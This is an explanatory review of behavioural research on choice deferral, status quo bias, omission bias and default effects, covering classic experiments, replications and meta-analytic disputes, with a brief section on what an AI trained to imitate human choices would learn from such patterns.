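# Choice Deferral and Status Quo Bias in Novel Decisions: The Behavioral Evidence and What an AI Trained to Imitate Humans Would Copy

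## What do choice deferral, status quo bias and omission bias mean?

Decision avoidance is the tendency to avoid a choice, or to settle it by leaving things as they are. Otto and colleagues (2014), in *Why We Decide Not To Decide*, apply the term to people who fail to decide, postpone deciding, or choose an option that involves no action or change. Psychologists were already writing about conflict between options in the 1930s, and later research on decision avoidance was mostly split into separate literatures, many of which focused on a single named effect. The effects look much alike to an observer, and a single decision can involve all of them.

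Suppose a clinic offers a child's flu vaccine as an injection, which protects slightly better, or as a nasal spray, which spares the child a needle. The parent may face what psychologists call decision conflict, the difficulty of choosing when each option is better in some respect. A parent who can't decide and says "next month" shows choice deferral, which means postponing a choice or declining to make one when options are available. A parent who would choose the spray if starting fresh, but chooses the injection because the child had it last year, shows status quo bias, which means choosing an option more often because it is the current or previous state.

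A school that vaccinates every pupil unless a parent returns a refusal form will probably vaccinate more children than a school that waits for signed consent. This difference is a default effect, meaning that people choose an option more often because it takes effect unless they opt out. Omission bias means preferring or excusing harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. For example, a parent may refuse a vaccine with a small risk of a grave side effect and accept a larger risk of the same harm from the flu. Some parents tell the doctor to choose, which is called delegation, or "buck-passing" in the psychological literature.

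None of these parents has necessarily made a mistake. An observer also can't tell from one parent's choice on one morning which tendency was at work, because the definitions are about choosing something "more often", and showing that requires a comparison.

### Four effects and how researchers measure them

*The psychology of doing nothing* (Anderson, 2003) brings the findings together as four effects: choice deferral, status quo bias, omission bias and inaction inertia. *The consequences of doing nothing* (Tykocinski and Pittman, 1998) describes inaction inertia, in which people who have passed up an attractive opportunity then turn down a clearly less attractive one of the same kind, although it would still leave them better off. The parent who missed the free vaccination day and now refuses to pay a modest fee may be an example.

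Anderson also traces all four effects to a common set of causes, chiefly the weighing of costs and benefits, the regret people expect to feel if things go badly, and the difficulty of selecting an option. Preference uncertainty (not knowing which option one prefers) acts through these causes. Because they include weighing costs and benefits, the model allows for people who avoid a decision for good reasons. Default effects and delegation are not listed separately among the four, though they are plainly related.

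Researchers measure choice deferral by giving people the option not to choose and counting how many take it. In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) asked 190 students to imagine buying products such as a laptop or an answering machine. Some saw one attractive model and others saw two. All of them could decline to buy, either to collect more information or to look for other models, but were warned that the models shown might not be available later. Dhar compared the share of students who declined, for either reason, across groups that saw different sets of models.

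A count like this mixes people who want more time with people who want none of the options. Berens and Funke (2020), in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral as two forms*, let 312 participants choose refusal or deferral separately in eight scenarios from student life. Refusal depended only on the situation, mainly on how attractive the options were. Deferral depended most on time pressure, but also on how hard the selection was and how indecisive the person generally was. Someone who looks at two dull gym courses and takes neither has made a decision. Berens and Funke also treat signing up for a course and never going as a separate case, because the person has already decided and is avoiding the action.

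Measuring status quo bias requires two wordings of the same problem. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave each student one of two versions of an investment question. In the first, the reader inherits a sum of money and chooses among four investments. In the second, the reader inherits a portfolio with much of its money already in one of the four. The bias is the increase in the share of students who choose an investment when it is the one already in the portfolio. The second version also says that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant, which removes one good reason to keep the existing investment.

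Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, distinguish three ways in which researchers have found omission bias, and the three ask people for rather different things:

- People judge the same bad outcome in two stories, one where a person brings it about and one where the person lets it happen. In one pair of stories a tennis player either recommends a salad dressing to which his opponent is allergic, or says nothing as the opponent orders it.
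- People compare a harmful act with a more harmful omission inside one decision. Researchers tell them, for example, that flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and ask for the highest death rate from a vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. An answer well below 10 counts as omission bias.
- People weigh a change that is better in one way and worse in another, and lean toward whichever option requires no act, though the two are equally desirable overall.

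The salad dressing story measures blame, while the vaccine question measures preference. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, would reserve the term omission bias for the preference, because blame and preference can differ. In these examples, the tennis player wants the harm, while the parent is trying to avoid it. Most of the literature uses one term for both, so it helps to check whether participants in each study made a choice or judged someone.

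Experiments on inaction inertia vary what a person has already missed. In one that Feldman and colleagues describe, participants considered a $500 rebate on a car after missing a rebate of either $750 or $2,500. Those who had missed the $2,500 rebate were less willing to take the $500, although it was worth the same in both cases.

### Separating inaction from the status quo

In most of these set-ups, doing nothing also keeps things as they are. The heir who leaves the portfolio alone and the parent who skips the vaccine both keep the status quo by not acting. A preference for that option could equally reflect attachment to the current state or reluctance to act. To distinguish these explanations, a study has to make change the result of inaction, so that people must act to keep what they have.

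Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron ran such a study in 1992. Their results, as Baron and Ritov summarize them two years later, were these:

| What the options required | What people favored |
|---|---|
| Keeping the status quo took an act; giving it up took none | Giving up the status quo |
| Both options took an act | No preference for the status quo |
| Both options brought something new; one took no act | The option that took no act |

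This evidence suggests that status quo bias was largely omission bias. Maurice Schweitzer's 1994 experiments also found that people preferred omissions when neither option was the status quo. But people in his study preferred the status quo when both options required action, where Ritov and Baron had found no such preference. Baron and Ritov then found a status quo preference independent of omission bias in new data of their own. The best reading is that the usual measure of status quo bias combines a strong tendency toward inaction with a less dependable tendency toward the existing state.

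A default can differ from the status quo. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a person who is not an organ donor and meets an enrollment system that registers everyone who does not object. The default would change the status quo by making that person a donor. They also describe a scenario by Ritov and Baron in which an investment manager decides whether to switch a client's shares and asks only whether the client objects. If the manager decides to switch, the client must object to preserve the status quo. Participants attributed the most regret to a client who did so and then lost money.

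The same problem affects any test of whether a person or machine prefers to do nothing. If "no" always means inaction, a respondent who tends to say "no" will look passive. Researchers can address this with paired framing, asking the same question twice with the default outcome reversed, to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome.

### What makes a pattern a bias

A bias is a departure from some standard. For status quo bias, Samuelson and Zeckhauser use the rational choice model, in which a person ranks the options and picks the top one. Only features that bear on the person's preferences can affect the choice, so neither the order of the options nor a label such as "current" should matter. If people are randomly assigned to see an option with or without that label, the same share should choose it in both groups, apart from chance.

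A matching test for choice deferral varies the number of options. It relies on a principle that Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, call value maximization, under which each option has a value and the person picks the one with the highest. If someone prefers "none of these" to either of two laptops, they must also prefer it when only the first laptop is offered. Under this principle, adding a second laptop can therefore reduce the number of people who choose "none of these" but cannot increase it.

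The standard statistical model of choice, the logit, builds in the same prediction. It gives each option $b$ on a menu $A$ a positive number $u(b)$, gives opting out a number $u(o)$ of its own, and makes the chance of each response proportional to its number:

$$P(\text{opt out from } A) = \frac{u(o)}{\sum_{b \in A} u(b) + u(o)}$$

If opting out and each laptop are worth 1, half of shoppers opt out when offered one laptop, and a third do when offered two. *The Decision-Conflict Logit* (Gerasimou, 2020) replaces only the fixed value of opting out, $u(o)$, with a quantity $D(A)$ that depends on the menu and can represent the difficulty of choosing from it. With one laptop, $D$ is zero because there is nothing to compare, so nobody opts out. If $D$ rises to 1 with two laptops, a third of shoppers opt out. One of the cases behind the model concerns doctors who would prescribe a drug when it was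 the only one available, but some of whom prescribed neither drug when there were two.

People can fail either test without making a mistake. Dhar points out that a second laptop can teach a shopper about the rest of the market, and a shopper who now expects better offers elsewhere has good reason to keep looking. Dhar also distinguishes indecision, where a person is not ready to commit, from indifference, where a person does not care which option they get. In the label test, an indifferent person who lets the word "current" break the tie shifts the share of people choosing each option but loses nothing. A failed test therefore shows that the classical model describes people badly, but it usually takes more evidence to show that anyone was worse off.

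Omission bias needs a different standard for what counts as a bias, because many people think doing harm is morally different from allowing it. Baron and Ritov call the preference a bias because it keeps people from achieving their own goals about outcomes. They do not argue that people are breaking rules they accept, since the preference persists in people who know they have it. Their argument works well in the vaccine case, where a parent who wants only for the child to live acts against that goal by choosing the larger risk of death. It is weaker against someone who sincerely believes that killing is worse than letting die regardless of the numbers, a moral disagreement that experiments cannot settle.

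By the same standard, people can also show action bias, which means acting when doing nothing would be at least as good. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, acknowledge work suggesting that action bias sometimes replaces omission bias. Which bias people show seems to depend largely on what they regard as normal in the situation. For instance, people expect a response after an earlier loss, and Feldman and colleagues report that the usual tendency to regret action more than inaction then weakens and can even reverse.

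### Two kinds of new decision

A decision can be new in two senses. An unfamiliar decision is new to the person making it, though others have faced it, such as choosing a first pension plan or deciding on a first child's first vaccine. An unprecedented decision is a kind nobody has faced before. Baron and Ritov mention a case that came much closer to this, the decision whether to seed hurricanes to weaken them. According to an argument from 1972, nobody should do it even if it reduced total harm, because the altered storm would hurt different people and the decision makers would be responsible for that harm.

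Unfamiliar and unprecedented decisions differ in whether other people have faced them before. A new parent deciding about a vaccine can ask a doctor, look up how often side effects occur, or do what the neighbors did. No one has made an unprecedented decision before, so ambiguity, which means not knowing the probabilities of the outcomes, is hard to avoid. An unfamiliar decision may involve no ambiguity. For example, a person playing roulette for the first time can know the odds exactly. The experiments described above used laptops, investments, vaccines and car rebates. Few of the students had probably inherited a portfolio, but many other people have. These results therefore bear on unfamiliar decisions at most, and applying them to unprecedented ones requires a further argument.

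### Learning from human choices

Imitation learning means training a system to produce the actions or words that humans produced in the same situation. A developer collects examples of situations and what people did in them, then adjusts the system until it assigns high probability to those responses. A base model, a language model trained only to predict text, learns from human writing in a similar way. A system that fits its examples well also reproduces how often people made each choice. If 30 of every 100 shoppers in the data looked at two similar laptops and bought neither, the system learns to give leaving without a laptop a probability of about 30 percent, whether those shoppers left because they were prudent or because they were tired.

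An AI trained to imitate humans may learn when people don't choose as well as what they choose, but only if its data records the non-choices. A shop's sales records, for example, leave out customers who didn't buy anything. If a decision is unfamiliar to the person facing it, the data may still include other people who faced the same one. If the decision is unprecedented, there are no examples to copy, so the system has to extend a pattern it learned elsewhere, which could be human reluctance to choose.

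## How strongly do people stick with the current state or the default?

Calling an option "current" makes people more likely to choose it, and the effect is largest for options that few people would otherwise pick. Samuelson and Zeckhauser showed this with a questionnaire given in class to 486 students, most of them first-year MBA students. Different versions presented the same option as the current one, as a change from the current one, or as one of several new options, with none labeled current.

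In one problem, a highway safety commission has to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. These are the percentages of students who chose each split when there were four to choose from:

| Cars / roads | This split is current | No split is current | Another split is current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 52 | 18 | 16 |
| 60 / 40 | 37 | 21 | 6 |
| 50 / 50 | 32 | 21 | 24 |
| 30 / 70 | 54 | 39 | 28 |

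Support for the 70/30 split nearly tripled when it was the current one. The groups were small (only 19 to 48 students saw any given split as current), so the single percentages are rough. To get a steadier figure, Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the results of six problems and fitted two lines. If $N$ is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is current, $S$ the share when that option is current and $A$ the share when another option is current, then roughly:

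$$S = 0.17 + 0.83N \qquad\qquad A = 0.83N$$

When two options are otherwise equally popular, making one of them the current state gives it 59 percent of choices and the other 41 percent. With four equally popular options, the current one gets 38.5 percent and each of the others 20.5 percent. The advantage shrinks as an option becomes more popular, from close to 17 points for one that almost nobody would otherwise choose to zero for one that everybody would. The results are consistent with about one student in six keeping whatever was current while the rest chose as they would have anyway, though a slight lean toward the current option in every student would produce the same totals.

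The current state also influences people's choices when they are choosing an amount. Students playing a water commissioner allocated water to a town during a drought, and learned what the previous commissioner had allocated. When that figure rose from 100,000 to 300,000 acre-feet, the average allocation rose about a quarter as much, from 153,000 to 200,000. The results were less consistent when students created the status quo themselves by leasing an airline fleet one year and choosing again the next. Their first choice clearly influenced the second in two versions of the task but not in the other two.

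### The replication

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original study's problems online with American adults, 311 in a first round and 316 a year later. They registered their plans in advance, a practice that came after the original study. They measured the bias with Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two percentages. The difference between 40 and 50 percent gives an *h* of about 0.2, and the difference between 25 and 50 percent gives about 0.5.

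The bias appeared in three of the four problems. In the budget problem, people chose every split more often when it was the current one than when it was a change, with an effect size (*h*) of at least 0.44 in both rounds. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 in a choice among college jobs and from 0.16 to 0.47 in the investment problem, where the difference for two of the four investments could have been due to chance.

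The fourth problem asked people to pick the color of a car they had ordered. In the original study, the bias was at least 0.45 for every color. Xiao and colleagues found no significant bias for any color in their first round, and significant bias for only two of the four colors in their second. They estimate that the original experiment had, on average, only a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported, so we should expect some unevenness.

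They suggest that the car problem failed to show the bias because a buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the color and knows exactly what will arrive. Someone who changes jobs has to move house and may dislike the new college. This explanation fits the job and car results well, but not the budget problem, where respondents showed a strong bias even though they would bear none of the cost of moving the money. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had noticed that this problem gives readers almost no information. A sensible reader may assume that somebody chose the current split for a reason.

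### Health plans, pensions and car insurance

People stick with the status quo much more in real decisions than in the questionnaires, but it's harder to tell how much of this is bias. Harvard University employees could change their health plan every year, but only about 3 percent did. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared newcomers with employees of the same age who had enrolled before 1980, when Blue Cross/Blue Shield was the dominant plan. Among those aged 32 to 41, 12 percent of newcomers chose Blue Cross, compared with 33 percent of long-standing members. Among those aged 52 to 61, 25 percent of newcomers and 50 percent of long-standing members did. Employees would have had to switch about ten times as often as they did in 1986 for the long-standing members' choices to come close to the newcomers'.

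Part of that gap probably reflects good reasons to stay. Blue Cross let members choose their own doctor, and a long-standing member who joined a rival plan might have had to give up a trusted doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept this choice, 466 members of the standard plan, about 5 percent of all enrolled employees, switched to it in one year. These people were willing to switch when they could keep their doctor, or when the comparison was easy.

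The pension data came from a scheme with 850,000 participants, most of them college teachers, who divided their contributions between a stock fund and a fund of bonds and similar assets. They could change the division every year at no cost, and nearly all of them knew it, but only 28 percent had ever done so. However, new participants divided their money in much the same way as existing ones, so the figures don't show that the existing participants wanted something else. Their own accounts are more revealing, since only a third thought their first allocation had been an informed choice, a quarter called it a guess, and very few could give a particular reason for leaving it alone.

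Xiao and colleagues describe a comparison between two American states that comes closer to an experiment. Drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for a lower premium, while drivers in New Jersey had a limited right and could pay more for the full one. In Pennsylvania 75 percent kept the full right, and in New Jersey 20 percent bought it. The two populations may differ in other ways, but the 55-point gap is far larger than any that Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula would predict. Because state law set what drivers got if they did nothing, this is also a default effect.

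### The size and spread of default effects

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out design with an opt-in design, in which people get the option only if they ask for it. On average, the two groups differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.68). In studies with a yes-or-no choice, opt-out designs raised the share of people who took the option by an average of 27 percentage points.

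Results varied widely across the 58 studies. Forty-six showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices, but this explained little of the difference between studies.

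*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) includes examples of both higher and lower uptake when an option was the default. In one company, 86 percent of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrollment was automatic, compared with 50 percent when they had to sign up. But when researchers asked parents about vaccinating their sons against human papillomavirus, 52 percent accepted under an opt-out design, compared with 75 percent under an opt-in design.

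The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In an online experiment on organ donation, 82 percent agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42 percent when not donating was the default, and 79 percent when there was no default and they had to answer. Compared with having no default, a default of donating raised agreement by only 3 percentage points, while a default of not donating lowered it by 37. Laurens van Gestel, whose review appears in Chambers's *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect* (2023), points out that defaults clearly raise consent to organ donation, but the evidence on actual donations is mixed.

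### How much survives correction for publication bias

Journals publish striking results more readily than null results, so the average effect across published studies tends to be too high. This problem, known as publication bias, became central to a dispute about "nudges", which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Nudges include defaults, reminders and simpler labels.

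Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of *d* = 0.43, with moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data by averaging over many models of that bias, which lowered the estimate to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

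Neither reply estimated the effect of defaults alone. The closest figure is Maier and colleagues' estimate for nudges that change the structure of a decision, a category that includes defaults. Their correction lowered it from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Using only the most precise result from each study, they got 0.23, and the data were about three times as probable if an effect existed as if it did not. For nudges that only provide information, the corrected estimate was zero and the evidence against an effect was strong.

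Szaszi and colleagues explicitly exempt defaults from their pessimism, but they base the exemption on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, not on a new test. That meta-analysis included a check for publication bias, which suggested that studies with *larger* effects were missing and that the true average might be 0.80. But the check infers missing studies from a lopsided spread of results, which can have other causes when the true effects differ this much. The average of 0.68 is therefore better read as a description of the published studies than as a prediction of the next default's effect.

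Government trials give another reason to expect smaller effects. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos gathered 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two "nudge units" that test such measures for public agencies. The nudges in these trials raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals, according to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024). DellaVigna and Linos attributed the gap mainly to selective publication and small samples in the journals. Maier and colleagues found signs that some unfavorable results were also missing from the government trials, although that evidence was weaker. Both averages combine defaults with other nudges, so they can't show how much default effects shrink outside journals.

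Some critics think such averages are useless. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, objects that the 8.7-point average combines results that can't sensibly be compared. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the near-zero averages for relying on corrections that assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Since 91 percent of the published effects are positive, a symmetrical spread around zero requires many unpublished negative ones. The data are equally consistent with most nudges doing very little and a few doing a lot.

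Replication Index also estimates that the positive effects average 0.37 after correction. This number is less reassuring than it looks, because an average of positive effects must be positive. If true effects were scattered evenly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would still average 0.40. The argument about symmetry is stronger, and it supports judging defaults on their own.

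Newer and larger syntheses have found little or no detectable average effect after correction. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of behavioral interventions, including financial incentives as well as nudges, and the average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering about 30 million people, in which the corrected effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero. Defaults probably have a larger average effect, since they make a large difference in settings such as retirement saving. But nobody in this dispute has produced a convincing corrected average for defaults, and their effects vary so widely that a particular default may do nothing.

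### What happens when people have more time

White and colleagues suspected that some of the spread comes from how long people have to decide. In their first experiment, 122 people could donate a ten-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. The default made almost no difference overall, with 50 percent donating when donation was the default and 48 percent when it was not. But the donation default increased giving among people who decided in under 1.6 seconds and reduced it among those who took longer than 3.9 seconds.

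Fast and slow deciders may be different kinds of people, so the next two experiments set the time limit at random and asked about a hypothetical donation. The percentages who chose to donate were:

| Experiment | Time allowed | Donation is the default | Keeping the money is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (119 people) | 2 seconds | 73 | 31 |
| Second | Unlimited | 50 | 57 |
| Third (222 people) | 2 seconds | 86 | 32 |
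| Third | Unlimited | 74 | 57 |

Neither difference under unlimited time was statistically significant, although the third experiment's came close. In a fourth experiment, with 637 people chosen to represent the American population, White and colleagues varied the actual time limit separately from what people knew about it. The short limit strengthened the default's effect even when people didn't know about the limit.

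People under the time limit in the third experiment took two seconds on average, which is very little time to read two options and click on one, so many of them probably ran out of time and received the default without choosing it. Defaults can work this way in practice, for example when a taxi passenger is rushing to catch a flight, but this is weak evidence of what people prefer. Other evidence also suggests that hurried thinking isn't the main cause. White and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving people a second mental task did not make them choose the default more often. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, concludes that nudges work about as well on people who are deliberating as on people who are not, and that they work better when people already wanted the option.

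Defaults can still have a large effect when people have a long time to decide. New employees had weeks to join a retirement plan, yet the default made a difference of 36 points. They may never have spent five minutes on the question, whereas everyone in the donation experiments had it on the screen in front of them.

### Why people stay put

The best-known explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) made it the standard account. Suppose one job pays better and another is closer to home. A person in the first job would lose money by switching, and a person in the second would lose time. If losses count for more than gains, both stay.

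Samuelson and Zeckhauser accepted loss aversion as one cause of the bias but not the only one, because they also found the bias in problems that did not mention gains or losses, such as those about car color, the safety budget and the airline fleet. That argument is weaker now. The car result did not replicate, and the fleet results were mixed from the start. When the budget problem included a current split, the options were to cut one program and raise the other by the same amount, which a reader could easily see as a loss and a gain.

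Researchers also dispute how large loss aversion is, and experiments on the status quo can't easily settle this. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students what change in rent would persuade them to move a firm between an older office and a more convenient new one, with the landlord paying the moving costs. Put on the same scale, students would give up about 10 percent of the rent to move to the better building but wanted a 22 percent reduction to move out of it. This gap could mean that losses weigh about twice as much as gains, but people who give losses no extra weight would also show a gap if they simply stay put unless they have a clear reason to move. Ritov and Baron found that people tend to let the status quo go when keeping it requires action, which counts against loss aversion as the main cause of status quo bias.

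A more mundane explanation is that switching takes money or effort. Fees can't explain the pension data, because changing the allocation was free, but the effort of thinking the decision through might. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that it can be rational to analyze a hard choice once and then keep the answer until circumstances change, though this defense doesn't fit well for participants who had guessed instead of analyzing the choice.

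Default studies provide little evidence on how effort affects whether people keep the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues asked two trained raters to judge how far each study's design made the default easier to choose, made it look like a recommendation, or made it feel like the status quo. They found no detectable relation between ease and the size of the default's effect. However, the studies rarely varied the effort needed to opt out, whereas governments do vary it. In Chile, people could once leave the organ donor register by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later they needed a notarized statement.

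Defaults that looked like recommendations had larger effects, and this result held up under a stricter statistical check that weakened the result for the status quo. People may reasonably treat a default as advice from someone who knows more than they do. If so, its influence should depend on who set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults did work less well on people who distrusted the person or body behind them. White and colleagues list another in which skeptical shoppers turned against the default. Effort and loss aversion can't easily explain such a reversal, since they only give people reasons to keep the default.

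## Do people put off choosing when the options conflict?

People do put off choices, but the evidence that conflict between the options causes this is much weaker than it seemed in the 1990s. That evidence begins with *Choice under Conflict*, in which Tversky and Shafir reported that people could become more likely to wait when a set of options grew or improved.

In their best-known experiment, people imagined that they wanted a CD player and were passing a store with a one-day sale. One group could buy a popular Sony for $99, well below its list price, or wait and do more research. The other group could also buy a more sophisticated Aiwa for $169, again well below list price. Roller (2011), in *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Effect on Decision Making*, gives these percentages:

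| Response | Sony alone | Sony and Aiwa |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the Sony | 66 | 27 |
| Buy the Aiwa | – | 27 |
| Wait | 34 | 46 |

If people maximized value, adding the Aiwa could not have raised the share who waited above 34 percent, since everyone who preferred the Sony to waiting could still buy it. The standard logit predicts that the share would fall to about 20 percent, because the two players sold equally well when offered together. Gerasimou's decision-conflict logit allows waiting to rise, but in the form described earlier nobody waits when offered a single option, and a third of these people waited when offered only the Sony.

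*Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (Shafir, 2003) describes another of the 1992 experiments, which mostly rules out that people waited because they had learned about the market from the second option. Participants first looked through a list of 12 gambles, so they knew what was available. They then saw two of the gambles and could either pick one or pay $1 to add a third, drawn at random from the list. They played their final choice for real money.

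Some people chose between a 65 percent chance of $15 and a 30 percent chance of $35, so one gamble had better odds and the other a bigger prize. Others chose between the same 65 percent chance of $15 and a 65 percent chance of $14, which is plainly worse. Both groups could also pay for another gamble. On average, people did so 64 percent of the time in the hard choice and 40 percent of the time in the easy one. Yet the hard pair included the best gamble from the easy pair, so people facing the hard choice had, if anything, less reason to pay.

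A third experiment used real goods. Eighty students had earned $1.50 for filling out a questionnaire. Half could swap the money for a metal pen, and 25 percent of that group kept the money. The other half could swap it for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, and 53 percent of them kept the money. The difference is large, but with only 40 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly have been anything from 8 to 48 percentage points.

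Conflict can also lead people to choose a different option instead of waiting. Shafir describes a study in which doctors decided which patient should have artery surgery first. When the choice was between a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies, 38 percent chose the man. When the list included a second woman much like the first, 58 percent chose him. None of the doctors postponed the decision, but they seem to have avoided choosing between the two women because they would have found that choice hard to justify.

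### Are people avoiding trade-offs, or just unsure which option is best?

Tversky and Shafir thought people put off choosing to avoid trade-offs, such as giving up a low price to get better sound. Dhar instead proposed that the cause is preference uncertainty, meaning that people hold back when no option is clearly ahead, however many trade-offs the choice involves.

If people defer because trade-offs are difficult, they should defer more when two laptops differ on four features than when they differ on two. If they defer because the options are too close, the number of differing features shouldn't matter as long as the laptops are about equally attractive. Dhar also expected that adding a clearly worse laptop would make people more willing to buy, because the better one would then have an obvious advantage over it.

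In Dhar's first study, each student saw one good model, two good models that differed on two features, two good models that differed on four, or a good model next to an inferior one. A separate group of 50 students had rated the models to check that the good ones really were about equally attractive. These are the percentages who declined to buy:

| Product | One good model | Two good, two features differ | Two good, four features differ | One good, one inferior |
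|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf speakers | 38 | 48 | 50 | 31 |
| Answering machine | 42 | 58 | 55 | 23 |
| Laptop | 42 | 50 | 48 | 30 |
| Electric shaver | 42 | 56 | 52 | 26 |

Adding a second good model raised deferral by 11 percentage points on average, and adding an inferior one lowered it by 14. The number of features on which the models differed had almost no effect. This pattern fits Dhar's account better than the trade-off account, because when there is only one good model, there is no trade-off for an inferior model to remove.

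To rule out learning about the market here too, Dhar ran a second study in which 300 students all saw the same five models before making any choice. Deferral again rose by 12 points when the second model was also good, and purchases rose by 19 points when it was inferior. A later study kept the options the same and changed only the task. Students deferred 17 points more often if they first rated how much each feature made them want each model than if they just read the descriptions. Rating the features made the two models seem closer in attractiveness but didn't change how similar they seemed. In another experiment, practice at making trade-offs weakened the effect of this closeness.

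These results look consistent, but the first study's finding is less certain than its statistics suggest. Dhar's test appears to treat each student's four answers as coming from four different students, because the reported statistic would otherwise be much smaller. Some students are probably reluctant to buy anything, so four answers from one student provide less information than one answer from each of four students.

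In *Choosing to Avoid* (1998), Mary Frances Luce offered a further explanation based on emotion. Some trade-offs are painful as well as difficult. A parent buying a car may find it upsetting to give up some safety for a lower price, and can escape the feeling by not choosing. Luce found that people may defer more when the trade-offs are hard.

### Forty replications

All of these effects are now in doubt. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, went back over the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 people in total. Some repeated an original experiment closely, and others tested the same idea with new materials. They covered three comparisons:

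- two options that require a trade-off, compared with a single option (Tversky and Shafir, and Dhar)
- two options that require a trade-off, compared with two where one is better in every respect (Tversky and Shafir)
- options with hard trade-offs, compared with options with easier ones (Luce)

They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. Small samples are unlikely to explain the results, because the replications averaged about 670 people each. A study of that size with two equal groups would detect a true rise from 34 to 46 percent, as in the CD-player experiment, about nine times in ten.

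Evangelidis and colleagues leave open the possibility that conflict sometimes leads to deferral. They say that researchers need to do more work to find a robust link between deferral and experimental *manipulations* of conflict, and those manipulations may not make people feel conflicted. An experimenter can put two CD players side by side, but someone who doesn't care much about CD players may not feel torn between them. The effect may also depend on conditions that nobody has identified yet.

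Daniel Mochon's *Single-Option Aversion* (2013), which Evangelidis and colleagues cite, found that people can be reluctant to buy when they see only one option, because they want something to compare it with. This complicates the comparison with a single option, because adding a second option would make some people readier to buy and others more hesitant, and the two effects could cancel out. Single-option aversion can't explain trouble with the other two comparisons, where everyone sees more than one option.

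The replications also matter for the disagreement between Dhar's account and Tversky and Shafir's, because both predict more deferral with two good options than with one, or than with a good option and a bad one. If that difference isn't reliable, we can't learn much about its cause from the 1997 experiments.

### Does a larger number of options make people give up?

Research on choice overload has had a similar history. Its most famous experiment, which Shafir also describes, took place in an upscale grocery store. When a tasting booth offered 6 jams, 40 percent of shoppers stopped and 30 percent of those bought a jam. When it offered 24, 60 percent stopped but only 3 percent of those bought one. So 12 of every 100 shoppers who passed bought jam when the booth offered 6, compared with about 2 when it offered 24.

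*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was close to zero, but the results varied widely. Some experiments found strong choice overload, while in others a larger selection made people more likely to choose or happier with their choice.

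Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) found that having more options does produce overload once the analysis accounts for the circumstances. Overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is hard, people don't know what they prefer, or they want to choose with little effort. They also found that these circumstances affect deferral about as strongly as they affect satisfaction, regret and switching, so researchers can use any of the four to measure overload.

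The two meta-analyses are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. We would expect an average effect near zero if large selections put some people off and help others. The overall effect that Chernev and colleagues report depends on which circumstances one treats as typical, so it doesn't show that a shop with 24 jams usually loses customers. Overload also doesn't show that conflict causes deferral, because reading about 24 jams takes longer than reading about 6, even for a shopper with a clear favorite.

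### Importance, time pressure and low value

People also defer more when a decision matters more. Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, found this in a series of seven experiments, whether or not the options conflicted. It happened even when waiting brought no benefit and cost money, but not when one option was clearly better than the rest. Taking longer to choose a surgeon than a sandwich makes sense if the extra time can improve the choice. People may be applying the same habit when extra time doesn't help.

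Berens and Funke found no link between a decision's importance and deferral in their scenarios from student life. But the odds of deferring were nearly three times as high when people experienced the decision as difficult (odds ratio 2.78). Having similarly attractive alternatives, which is closer to what Dhar varied, was not linked to deferral. Berens and Funke didn't vary importance, difficulty or similarity systematically, so these results can't show what causes what. For example, students may call a decision difficult partly because they have just put it off.

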